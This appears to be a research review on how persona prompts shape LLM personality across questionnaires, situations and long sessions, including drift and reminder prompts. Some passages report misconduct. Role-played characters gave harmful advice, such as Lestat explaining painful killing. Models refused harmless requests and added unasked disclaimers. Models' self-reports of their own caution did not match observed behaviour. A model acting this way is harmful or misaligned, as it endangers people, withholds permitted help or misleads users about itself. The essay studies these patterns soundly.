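Traits need not show up in models as they do in people, though most of the evidence so far assumes that they should. Extraverts may take more risks because they seek excitement and respond strongly to rewards. That doesn't apply to a model that counts as extraverted because it is chatty, so there is no reason to expect it to turn over more cards. If its extraversion score doesn't predict its play, the card game may be a poor test of extraversion in models. Kocielnik and colleagues list whether human tests transfer to models as an open question.

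This objection greatly weakens the 52% figure as evidence that models contradict themselves. The result shows only that the models' traits and choices don't fit together the way people's do.

One way around the objection is to ask models about habits they actually have. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* did this with 300 questions about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers formed five scales. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary prompts on the same five qualities. This comparison needs no theory from human psychology, because a model whose answers describe it as cautious should also look cautious to the raters.

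The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09. The highest was .40, for verbosity, though with 25 models even that could be chance. The correlation for caution was −.14, although people rated caution more reliably than any other quality. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The human ratings were noisy, but by the study's estimate, accurate self-reports could still have produced correlations of .55 to .78. So the gap between self-reports and ratings doesn't come only from borrowed traits.

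In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used real requests for help or advice, each with five ready-made replies that earlier research had linked to traits and values through people's ratings. They calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write each reply, and used these likelihoods to rank the Big Five traits for each model. Rankings from two Big Five questionnaires had an average correlation of .77 with each other, but the rankings from the replies correlated with the two questionnaires at only .26 and .11. Ranking just five traits is crude, and individual models ranged from strong agreement between replies and questionnaires to strong disagreement.

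People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the questionnaires and the replies measure something in common. This partly answers the objection, though a reply that reveals a trait in a person might not reveal it in a model.

Song and colleagues also suggest that models' self-descriptions look orderly partly because questionnaire items make it obvious which trait they measure. When the researchers reworded the items to hide the trait, models answered related items less consistently, so some of the apparent personality may come from recognising the test.

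### Persona prompts that did reach behaviour

Other studies found that persona prompts affect more than questionnaire answers, although the sycophancy result might suggest otherwise. In *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the questionnaire and 5 in its written responses to a short scenario. Role-play prompts nevertheless substantially changed both kinds of score across the models tested. Two LLM judges scored the written responses.

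*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. The researchers wrote small decision tasks, such as dividing points, and kept 11 that tracked the intended part of a trait in people. The correlations were modest (.21 to .54) and came from at most 94 people, all tested in Chinese. The researchers then prompted 14 models to show each trait at a high level (a target of 4 out of 5) or a low one (a target of 2). In 12 of the 14 models, self-reports were closer to the targets than decisions were.

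The decisions still changed with the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the high target by 0.73 points on average and the low one by 0.34. Since the targets are 2 points apart, its average decisions under the two prompts must have differed by at least 2 − 0.73 − 0.34 = 0.93 points, a substantial effect on a five-point scale. Part of this effect may come from the model's stated reasons rather than its choices, because the LLM judge scored the two together.

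Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the model state its traits, work out which of them the situation involved, and plan how to act consistently with them before deciding. This reduced the gap between self-report and decision, measured as the average squared difference, in 12 of 13 models. The average gap fell by 21%, from 1.130 to 0.892. In a comparison on seven models, a plain reminder of the persona reduced the gap by about four-fifths as much as the full procedure.

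These results count against a strong version of step 3, because prompts changed decisions and a more careful prompt improved consistency. They don't refute it, since the remaining gap was about twice the 0.445 that the researchers found in people, and the improvement was measured in only one run per model. *The Personality Illusion* suggests changing models' activations instead, but didn't try it. Steering would have to pass the same test, because a vector that changes how a model describes itself may not change its choices in a game.

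## One personality prompt in several situations

A persona prompt usually has to work in more than one kind of conversation. A shop's chatbot prompted to be outgoing may make small talk with one customer and argue about a refund with the next. If it seems outgoing only in the small talk, that supports step 1, the claim that a model's personality shifts with context. It's much less clear that this supports step 2, the claim that the shift is a fault, because people are also less outgoing when they argue about money.

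### Four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, tested this with pairs of AI agents. One agent had a prompt that set a single Big Five trait high or low, such as "You are an introverted person: reserved, quiet, and reflective". Its partner had no assigned personality. The pairs held four kinds of conversation:

- **Ice-breaking.** The agent answers three casual questions, such as what it likes to do in its free time.
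- **Negotiation.** The agent is a buyer who wants a refund, and its partner is a seller who wants a bad review taken down.
- **Group decision.** The two agents agree on which of five artworks to save first from a museum fire, starting from opposite rankings.
- **Empathy.** The partner mentions something painful, such as failing an exam again, and the agent has to respond supportively.

The researchers scored the agent's personality in three ways. Word-counting software measured how often the agent used certain kinds of words, such as swear words or words for positive emotions. A trained classifier labelled the agent's utterances as high or low on each trait. An LLM judge, given the type of conversation, rated each trait from 1 to 5.

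The judge's ratings of the high and low agents differed most in ice-breaking and the group decision, and least in negotiation and empathy. The classifier also separated them best in ice-breaking, but only about as well in the group decision as in the negotiation. This may be because the judge adjusted for the task, while the classifier used only the words.

The differences in word counts between high and low agents kept the same direction and almost exactly the same size in all four conversations. Words for positive emotions made up 10.3% of what agreeable agents wrote in both ice-breaking and the refund dispute. For disagreeable agents, the figure was 4.6% in both. This is puzzling, because a tense dispute would normally contain fewer happy words than a chat about hobbies. In the same table, neurotic agents use fewer negative words than calm ones, so those labels are probably the wrong way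 round. If the counts are right, the prompt fixed the agent's vocabulary almost regardless of the situation, which would count against step 1.

Han and colleagues also measured the agents' behavior. By the end of the negotiation, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of their refund, while disagreeable ones had mostly stayed below 10%. In the group decision, the agreeable agents' rankings moved 6 or 7 points, compared with less than 3 for the disagreeable agents, on a measure where adopting the partner's ranking would score 12. So the agreeableness prompt had a large effect on the negotiation, even though the judge found trait differences harder to see there. The "agreeable" prompt in *The Personality Illusion* barely affected sycophancy, but making concessions in a negotiation is a more natural sign of agreeableness than sycophancy is.

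These results need repeating on a larger scale. Han and colleagues don't name the model or say how many conversations they ran, but all their agreement rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten conversations per condition. In that case, the 90% agreement rate for agreeable agents in the museum task and the 70% rate for disagreeable ones differ by only two conversations.

### Adding a role and a style

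Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, looked at some parts of a situation separately. They had GPT-5.2 produce 1,080 dialogues in English and another 1,080 in Japanese. The prompt either set one trait high or left personality unspecified. It also gave the model a role (chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop, or customer) and sometimes included an instruction to be as emotional or as rational as possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated GPT-5.2's traits.

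The table shows the percentage of the variation in each trait's ratings that came from each factor in the English dialogues. The first three columns compare the trait prompt with the role, and the last three compare it with the style.

| Trait | Prompt | Role | Prompt × role | Prompt | Style | Prompt × style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25 | 42 | 12 | 73 | 6 | 0 |
| Conscientiousness | 13 | 17 | 20 | 7 | 64 | 4 |
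| Extraversion | 29 | 25 | 0 | 33 | 20 | 4 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 45 | 2 |
| Neuroticism | 93 | 3 | 1 | 73 | 7 | 7 |

The columns with a × show interactions, which measure how much the prompt's effect depends on the role or style. Extraversion has a large role effect and no interaction with role, so some roles sounded more outgoing than others, but the prompt added about the same amount in each. Like steering with a constant coefficient, the prompt raised the trait's level without making it steadier across roles.

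For conscientiousness, by contrast, the largest effect is the prompt's interaction with role. Even without a trait prompt, salespeople and customers sounded more conscientious than chat partners, so the prompt may have had less to add in those roles.

The large style effects are poor evidence of instability. The model had two instructions about how to talk and followed both. "As rational as possible" is a strong instruction, and a rational speaker sounds much like a conscientious one. The role effects can also be explained without instability, since buying a microwave offers few chances to be imaginative. When the model was a chat partner, the neuroticism prompt ("anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying") produced the maximum rating in every style. So a prompt can keep a trait steady across styles, at least at the top of the scale, where the ratings can't show further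 variation.

No people rated the dialogues. A second LLM judge's ratings correlated strongly with the first's for neuroticism (.90) but only moderately for agreeableness (.50).

Nagao and colleagues suggest that if the way a trait comes across depends on role and style, steering one trait may not produce stable behaviour either. They didn't test this, but it is a reasonable worry about step 4, the claim that directions inside the model carry traits more steadily than prompts do.

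### When a task leaves little room for the persona

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) used a wider range of tasks. They gave five open models a personality, an occupation, a political stance or a mood. Each model then answered questionnaires, wrote a personal story and 20 Facebook updates, and answered everyday questions such as "What music do you like to listen to?" In one version of the questions, a second model replied and the first model wrote another answer.

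GPT-4o labelled each piece of writing, for example as introverted or extraverted. The researchers measured consistency by entropy, which for two labels is

−[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

where p is the proportion of texts with one of the labels. If all the texts get the same label, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly, it is 1. With nine extraverted texts out of ten, it is 0.47. For assigned personalities, average entropy ranged from 0.25 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.42 for the smallest Llama. For a single trait, that would be roughly one odd label in 25 and one in 12.

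The models were most consistent in questionnaires, stories and Facebook updates. In the question-and-answer tasks, they were no more consistent about assigned characteristics than about unassigned ones. Two things partly explain this. The models tended to be happy, agreeable and conscientious by default, so they could be consistent about unassigned traits too. And if GPT-4o was unsure which label to give, the researchers counted the text as random. An answer about music that revealed nothing about the speaker's politics therefore lowered the consistency score, even though it didn't contradict the persona.

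The models did have real trouble staying antagonistic or careless, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards socially desirable answers. A novelist who wants a consistently nasty villain could fairly complain about this. It also gives some support to step 3, the claim that better prompting can't fix the problem, though the prompts were short and most of the models were small.

### Places and life events

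*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest shifts. The researchers gave models a 60-question Big Five test before and after telling them that they were in a particular place or going through a life event. The six places included a bar, a campus and a workplace, and the six events included marriage, divorce and job loss. The researchers collected 39,240 trait scores from four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b) and two agent frameworks (AutoGen and CAMEL), which are software that wraps a model in extra instructions and manages its messages. Both frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini.

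Each trait has twelve questions, so scores run from 12 to 60. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, or about 1.7 points per question, which is most of the way from "agree" to "disagree". GPT-4o-mini on its own typically lost only about 2 points. Both use the same model, so something about the framework must cause most of the drop. The place itself is an unlikely cause, because the drop appeared nearly everywhere. AutoGen also lost 16 to 18 points after graduating, though graduating has no obvious reason to lower conscientiousness.

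The instructions are the main problem with using these results as evidence for step 1. After naming the place and event, the researchers told the model, "Immerse yourself fully in this situation," and added that both might influence its thoughts and reactions. They also showed the model its earlier scores. Its answers may have changed because it was following the instructions. Testing this would have required a control with the same instructions and an uneventful setting, such as an ordinary afternoon.

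#### Are the human and model figures comparable?

Yu and colleagues also compare the models with people. Their average coefficients for the effect of a place range from 0.32 to 0.80 for people and from 0.016 to 0.082 for models. These figures don't support the conclusion that people change at least several times as much as models.

The researchers define the coefficient as the expected change in a trait score. They report that Gemini's openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points in some places, so some of its coefficients should be near 10. But its coefficients for both traits are negative in all six places, and none is below −0.17, so they can't be changes in points. Every model coefficient is also smaller in magnitude than its standard error, so none is distinguishable from zero. The human benchmark is also uncertain. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*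 describes the research on places and momentary personality as sparse, with mixed findings.

For life events, by contrast, some models seem to change far more than people. The researchers divide each change by a standard deviation, and the result depends heavily on which one they use. Suppose extraversion falls by 10 points. The effect is 1.25 if they divide by a standard deviation of 8 between people, and 20 if they divide by a standard deviation of 0.5 between a model's repeated runs. Gemini's reported effect of divorce on extraversion is −18.5, which probably reflects how repeatable its answers were more than how much they changed.

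A more basic problem is that, within a trait, some columns are constant multiples of others. For conscientiousness, Claude's effects are 1.4 times the human effects in all six events, apart from rounding, and GPT-OSS's are 1.7 times the human effects. The other traits have constant multipliers too. For places, GPT-OSS's extraversion coefficients are all 1.6 times Gemini's, with identical standard errors. Independent measurements would not produce such constant ratios, so these columns can't count as evidence without an explanation.

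#### What survives

When GPT-4o-mini had no assigned personality, a divorce scenario lowered its extraversion by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism by 11.6. The human figures that Yu and colleagues cite show almost no change in extraversion and, if anything, slightly lower neuroticism. The timing differs, since the model was told it was "currently going through" the divorce. Still, its answers look more like a popular image of a divorced person than like the research findings.

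Assigning a personality made the scores steadier. With extraversion set to a medium level, GPT-4o-mini averaged about 35 points, which left ample room for the score to rise or fall, and divorce lowered it by only 2.9 points. With neuroticism set to a medium level, the neuroticism score rose by 3.6 points. A plain persona prompt therefore removed more than two-thirds of each shift. This is evidence against step 3, but only from one model's self-reports.

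Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-120b exam questions in some of these situations to see whether the changes affected its reasoning. They say in one place that stressful situations tended to improve reasoning and in another that such situations often made it worse, so the effect remains largely unclear.

### Does a trait have to look the same everywhere?

Han and colleagues interpret their results through Whole Trait Theory, which the psychologists William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed to explain how people can have stable traits and still behave differently from one hour to the next. In this theory, a personality state has the same content as a trait but lasts for a shorter time, so someone who has been talkative for the past half hour is in an extraverted state. A trait is the whole distribution of a person's states over several weeks, including its average and spread. An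 extravert's states are more extraverted on average than an introvert's, but the extravert may well be the quieter of the two at a given moment. The explanatory half of the theory holds that goals, beliefs and emotions produce the states.

A person's states vary considerably over time. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports repeated measurements of people's states in daily life. Stable differences between people accounted for 48% (extraversion) to 58% (agreeableness) of the variation. The rest came from changes within each person over time and measurement error.

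Some AI researchers cite a more extreme figure from *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), which scored three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users and attributed about 73% of the variation to differences within a person. But the paper used two scoring methods, and their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only .06. Much of the 73% could therefore be noise, which makes the daily-life figures a better benchmark.

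By that benchmark, persona prompts can make a model too rigid. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 play these Reddit users in different forums and give trait ratings. When the prompt named both the user's fixed traits and the forum, differences between personas accounted for 80% of the variation in ratings, compared with roughly half for differences between people in daily life. Harry, Ngong and colleagues also found that three models gave nearly the same reply to users with very different psychological profiles. A student panicking over an assignment needs some reassurance before the explanation, and a tutor whose personality never varies won't provide it.

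### The case for adaptation and the case against

Han and colleagues conclude that the variation they found was adaptation, because it followed the goals and mood of each conversation. They admit that more work is needed to show that this adaptation serves the same purpose as it does in people. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) offers weak support from inside the model. Different questions about the same topic produced similar patterns in neurons associated with personas, so the model's internal response to a situation was at least somewhat orderly. The support is weak because the paper's statistical method picks out whatever best separates the topics. Questions on one topic also share vocabulary, so some clustering would be expected whether or not the model's personality changed.

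Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, reach the opposite conclusion. They found that models' questionnaire scores varied more than people's between repeated tests, and that rewording the questions changed the models' answers. They propose that a model's personality is "distributed" and driven by its input, whereas human personality is stable over the long term.

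Both camps describe personality as a distribution, which suggests a weakness in the argument for adaptation, because any set of scores forms a distribution. Tosato and colleagues got one by shuffling questions, and nobody thinks that a model adapts its personality to question order. To support the adaptation reading, researchers have to show that the variation follows relevant features of the situation and that the resulting behaviour is appropriate. The results of Han and colleagues give some evidence for the first. They don't address the second, because the researchers had no human conversations for comparison and no one to judge what a good reply would have been.

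The best opposing argument is that developers should control how the agent behaves, so it should be judged against their instructions rather than against human behaviour. A developer who writes "be outgoing" may want the agent to be outgoing in negotiations too, even if a human extravert would tone it down. But a two-line prompt rarely specifies how outgoing the agent should be when a customer complains, and filling that gap sensibly is part of following the instruction. If the developer writes "stay just as cheerful when customers complain" and the agent still turns solemn, the developer is right to call that a fault.

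Some kinds of variation would bother almost any user or developer. One is a change caused by something irrelevant, such as the software that passes messages to the model. AutoGen's drop in conscientiousness is probably an example. Another is a change in the quality or honesty of the work. A tutor may reasonably become gentler when a student mentions a divorce, but it should still check the student's algebra as carefully as before. Two personas also shouldn't become indistinguishable in a situation that has room for both, as when a villain and a hero in a game offer the player the same polite help. An agent that can't change its tone at all is also faulty, even though it would look stable on a personality questionnaire.

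### A test that separates the two

Most of these experiments describe each situation in only one way, so we can't tell whether the model responded to the situation or to the wording. Harry and Feng show how much wording can matter. They simulated people's reactions to advertisements for a medical trial and checked the direction of six effects against a real survey. Five of the six matched with fixed personas, but none matched after the researchers added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme.

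A better test would use at least two wordings of every situation. The extraversion scores below are invented.

| Model and prompt | Small talk, wording 1 | Small talk, wording 2 | Refund dispute, wording 1 | Refund dispute, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, outgoing | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Model A, reserved | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Model B, outgoing | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Model B, reserved | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

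A researcher who used wording 1 for the small talk and wording 2 for the dispute would get identical results from the two models. In both, the outgoing agent falls from 4.6 to 3.4 and the reserved one from 2.1 to 1.4. All four columns are needed to see the difference. Model A's scores depend mostly on the situation. Its outgoing agent averages 4.5 in small talk and 3.5 in the dispute, and rewording changes the score by only 0.2. Model B's scores depend only on the wording.

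Model A could still be reliably wrong. So before the experiment, the developer or a panel of users should write down whether and how each trait should change in each situation. They should also include details that should make no difference, such as a customer writing from a train. Nobody should tell the model to immerse itself in anything. The scoring should cover decisions as well as style, because a buyer can sound friendly while refusing to raise its offer. The raters shouldn't know which persona prompt the agent had, and at least some of them should be people.

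The shift counts as adaptation if it is much larger than the effect of rewording, goes in the direction the panel wrote down, and leaves the outgoing agent more outgoing than the reserved one wherever the situation allows them to differ. It counts as a fault if it depends on the wording or the irrelevant details, or reliably goes against what the panel wanted.

Another check is to continue the conversation after the refund dispute, with the customer going back to chatting about the weekend. An agent that had toned itself down for the argument should become outgoing again, while one whose persona has drifted may stay subdued.

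## Personas over long conversations and coding sessions

The experiments so far changed the test or the situation. The ones in this section set a persona once and let the conversation run. A persona prompt usually comes at the very beginning, and after a few hours of work it may be a tiny fraction of the model's context. Its influence may fade as the text accumulates. This is called persona drift, and it is probably the best reason to think that prompts are too fragile. But a developer can simply repeat the prompt, so these experiments bear mainly on step 3, the claim that better prompting can't fix the problem.

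### Eight rounds with another chatbot

Li, Liu and colleagues published an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might be "Always reply in French", and the other might call for lots of joy. Afterward, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what the chatbot does in London as a tourist, and had the chatbot answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by how likely it was to be French, so the scores didn't depend on an LLM judge.

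In tests across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also gradually began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never been given. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are now very old, so the finding of drift within eight rounds is mainly of historical interest, but the proposed explanation is still influential.

When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. The weights add up to 1, so the average share per token shrinks as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. Li and colleagues measured the prompt's actual share in LLaMA2-7B and found that it stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They called this attention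 decay and suggested that it contributes to the drift.

They rightly present this as a hypothesis. They plotted the attention share for a much smaller model than the one whose drift they charted, and two quantities can both fall over a conversation without one causing the other.

A rival explanation is that models imitate their own earlier replies. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) gave four open models an instruction, such as to respond in bullet points, followed by up to 49 prewritten exchanges. The earlier replies all followed the instruction in one version and all broke it in another. The models complied far more often when the earlier replies had followed the instruction, and the gap grew as the conversation got longer. Distance from the instruction alone can't explain this gap, because the two histories were almost equally long, at about 4,700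 and 4,900 tokens for 50 turns of questions and answers.

A simpler explanation is that models copy their own earlier replies, as they did in CAPE when Sandhan and colleagues filled the conversation history with neutral answers. Each lapse would then become an example for the next reply, so drift would reinforce itself. Both explanations could be true, with fading attention causing the first lapse and imitation causing the rest. However, Robinette and colleagues tested older models on formatting and forbidden words, and personality may not work the same way.

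Having two chatbots talk to each other also makes it harder to measure the effect of conversation length, because the models can influence each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate each other for 20 turns. Each model tended to settle into its own style, and when two different models were paired, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners a lot, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Scripting the user's side of the conversation is a better way to isolate the effect of length.

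### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The persona prompt was fairly strong: it included a paragraph of biography and instructions to stay in character and not reveal being an AI, even if asked directly.

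Each dialogue lasted more than 100 rounds, which is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs. In half of the dialogues the user interviewed the character ("What is your favorite book or author?"), and in the other half the user wanted ordinary help ("Could I have a recipe for shortbread?"). The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same set of test questions after each cut. Because the questions stayed the same, any change in the answers must have come from the conversation history.

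An LLM judge rated how well each reply fitted the character's knowledge and style, and whether it broke character. In the task dialogues, the ratings fell significantly below their starting level by about round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds.

Some of that contrast may come from the requests, since a shortbread recipe gives the model less chance to show Gaston's personality than a question about his childhood. When the researchers asked the same questions about the character after both kinds of dialogue, the answers got worse in both, with no significant difference. So task work may not erase the character much faster than an interview does, even though the character is less visible during tasks.

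As the characters faded, the models were turning back into the ordinary Assistant. The characters' Big Five profiles, which the judge scored from interview answers, moved away from the correct profiles and towards the profile of the same model with no persona. This shift towards the default was larger after task dialogues. The researchers also looked for combinations of words that set a character's answers apart from the default ones, such as "Gaston" together with "fights", and found 41% fewer by the last round. One might expect this return to the Assistant if training has made that persona much more probable than a character such as a vampire.

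Personas faded less in larger models, but the decline was still significant in the largest ones. The dialogues fit well within every model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process, so the persona prompt was still part of the input.

#### Safer, and less in character

At the start, models playing characters answered harmful requests more often than the default Assistant did. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first gave advice on how to kill someone painfully, but refused the same request after 102 rounds of interview. Across the study, refusals of harmful requests rose towards the default level as the models stayed less in character.

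This complicates step 2, the claim that the shift is a fault. A game studio that wants a vampire loses the character, but most people would be glad about the refusal. The drawback is that after long interviews the models also refused harmless requests more often, such as a question about how to stage a massacre for a TV show. A developer would presumably want the character to last and the harmful answers never to appear, and waiting for the character to fade achieves neither.

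Drift is more clearly a fault when the persona serves a specific purpose. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is supposed to ask questions and let students work out the answers. If the tutor drifts back to the model's default persona, it will start giving out solutions, and the student will learn less even if the solutions are all correct.

### Questioning a copy of a coding session

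Many people now spend hours coding with a model that has no assigned character, only its default persona. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 57 real sessions that 29 people donated, mostly software work in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user messages. The main one had 1,242 user messages and 9,643 steps, because an agent takes many steps, such as opening files and running tests, for each message it receives.

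Asking about the model's personality during a session would change the session. So the researchers copied the text up to a chosen point, added a question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. They could repeat this at as many points as they liked without changing the original.

The main results come from five questions about coding, out of a set of 25. The five included "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that began by disclaiming personal preferences could get a 3, while one that said "Python" and gave reasons, as a human colleague might, got a 0.

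A low score after a long session could simply mean that long inputs degrade a model's answers. To check this, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. Their measure is the difference between the two:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A positive gap means that the content of the session, over and above its length, moved the model away from the cautious Assistant style. Here are five of the 23 models, with scores averaged over 12 points in the main session:

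| Model | After filler | After real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Knowing a model's developer, or whether it was a reasoning model, did not help predict the size of its gap.

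The gap alone can mislead, as the last two rows show. Llama 3.3 70B kept to the cautious style in both conditions, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly used it in either, so its use of the style couldn't fall much. The scoring also treats that style as the correct default, which it evidently wasn't for Opus 4.1.

Ding and colleagues say that they measured register, a manner of speaking, and that they don't assume a persistent self underneath it. The answers to their other questions support this reading. When asked "Who are you?" or "Are you a person?", the models answered almost as they did after filler, with an average gap of only 0.09 among six models that drifted. Factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" showed practically no gap. The models mostly changed in how freely they talked about tastes and experiences. These scores come only from the models' text, though researchers can also look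 for drift in a model's activations.

### A shift that comes early and stays

The researchers sampled the main session more densely near its start and found that, for most of the Claude models they tested, nearly all of the drift had happened within 25 steps rather than building up over thousands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps and a gap of 0.68 after 25. Opus 4.1 never developed a gap.

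Later parts of the sessions added little. The models usually saw only a window of about 30,000 characters, which alone would limit any build-up, but there was no growth in a check with untruncated text either.

When a session gets too long, the coding software replaces the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, didn't help with drift. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, which is too small to matter. If the drift came from accumulated clutter, compaction should have reset it.

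The shift looks more like a model picking up a way of talking from whatever real work is in front of it than like gradual drift. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced about the same shift, so the particular history hardly mattered. In the 23-model comparison, the other models were continuing a session that Claude had written, so some of their shift may be imitation of Claude. Whether each model would shift as much in a session of its own remains untested.

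#### How large is the effect?

The figure of 17 out of 23 comes from one session and mostly from one judge. When Ding and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap under the same judge was only 0.17. Across five judges from different model families, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so even its direction depended on the judge. The consensus was 0.04, so the shift for that model is close to zero.

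The judges agreed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Newer models are not always steadier. In tests from September 2026, GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01, while Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of all, 1.20.

The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. Sonnet 5's gap was 0.20 against filler but 0.68 against an empty context, so even meaningless text seems to make the model's style considerably less cautious.

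#### Is it a fault?

There is no obvious harm in a model expressing a liking for Python after an afternoon of debugging, and some users would prefer it. If this were the only effect, it would be weak support for step 2.

In a simpler test, the researchers asked the models for one bash command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) with no introduction or formatting. The Claude models broke this rule more often after real sessions than after filler, and their replies were typically 1.5 to 10 times as long. A program that expects a bare command could fail on such a reply, so this is a fault by the developer's own standard. But these changes didn't correspond closely to changes in the personality score. Opus 4.1's replies were typically 7 to 10 times as long, even though its personality score barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no trouble when the researchers asked for an exact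 output, such as a single word.

### One reminder in the middle of a session

Ding and colleagues then tried to undo the shift with a short insertion they call an anchor. The first part is a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. The second is a request for a bash command in the right format, with an example. Both parts include a scripted reply, and the full anchor is about 78 tokens long.

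Inserting the anchor once, just before the question, brought nearly every model close to the maximum score of 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score had not declined after 20 further exchanges, and Claude Sonnet 5's was still near the maximum about 100 messages later. Among four Claude models, the anchor worked somewhat better in a recent user message than in the system prompt, which fits the idea that recent text influences a model more.

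A reminder might work because of what it says or merely because it interrupts the session. To find out, the researchers built placebos with the same four-message structure and irrelevant content, such as converting two kilometres to metres. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
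| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Reminder and format rule stated twice, no example | 2.99 |

The anchor gained 1.37 points and the placebos between 0.36 and 0.62, so roughly a quarter to a half of the benefit came from having any fresh, orderly exchange, and the rest came from the anchor's content. The content contributed almost nothing for output formats that the anchor had never demonstrated. Sonnet 5 got the format right 82% of the time with no insertion, 90% with the anchor and 89% with the unit-conversion placebo. A few tidy replies just before the request were enough to produce most of the improvement, as one would expect if the model was copying the recent style.

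With the anchor, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.47 after filler to 3.00, and Opus 4.1's rose from 0.88 to 2.77. Both models ended well above their own baselines because they were following a new instruction, not returning to their original personas. The anchor was an instruction stating that they had no preferences, and the judge gave higher scores to answers that disclaimed preferences.

This is still bad news for step 3, because a 78-token instruction set a trait almost at will in the middle of a very long session, and the trait lasted for some time. The instruction didn't need a clever design, since stating it twice worked as well.

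### Keeping a simulated student in character

Models' training already encourages the behavior that the anchor was meant to produce. Keeping a model in a character unlike its default may be harder. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using 1,200 conversations with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD, a condition that involves inattention and restlessness, who tells a friend about the school day. Such simulated students could help test tutoring software, but only if they stay in character throughout the conversation.

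Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. After every four messages, four LLM judges without access to the persona prompt rated 18 symptoms in those messages from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. Without repair, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student hardly seemed to have ADHD.

The researchers tried three kinds of repair:

- **Repeating the persona.** The model received the complete persona description again.
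- **A short reminder.** Two sentences told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt.
- **A tailored correction.** Another model compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote specific advice, for example to show more restlessness.

They gave the first two either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved by more than about 4 points. They gave the tailored correction only when the score had moved that much.

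| Repair | First score | Last score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
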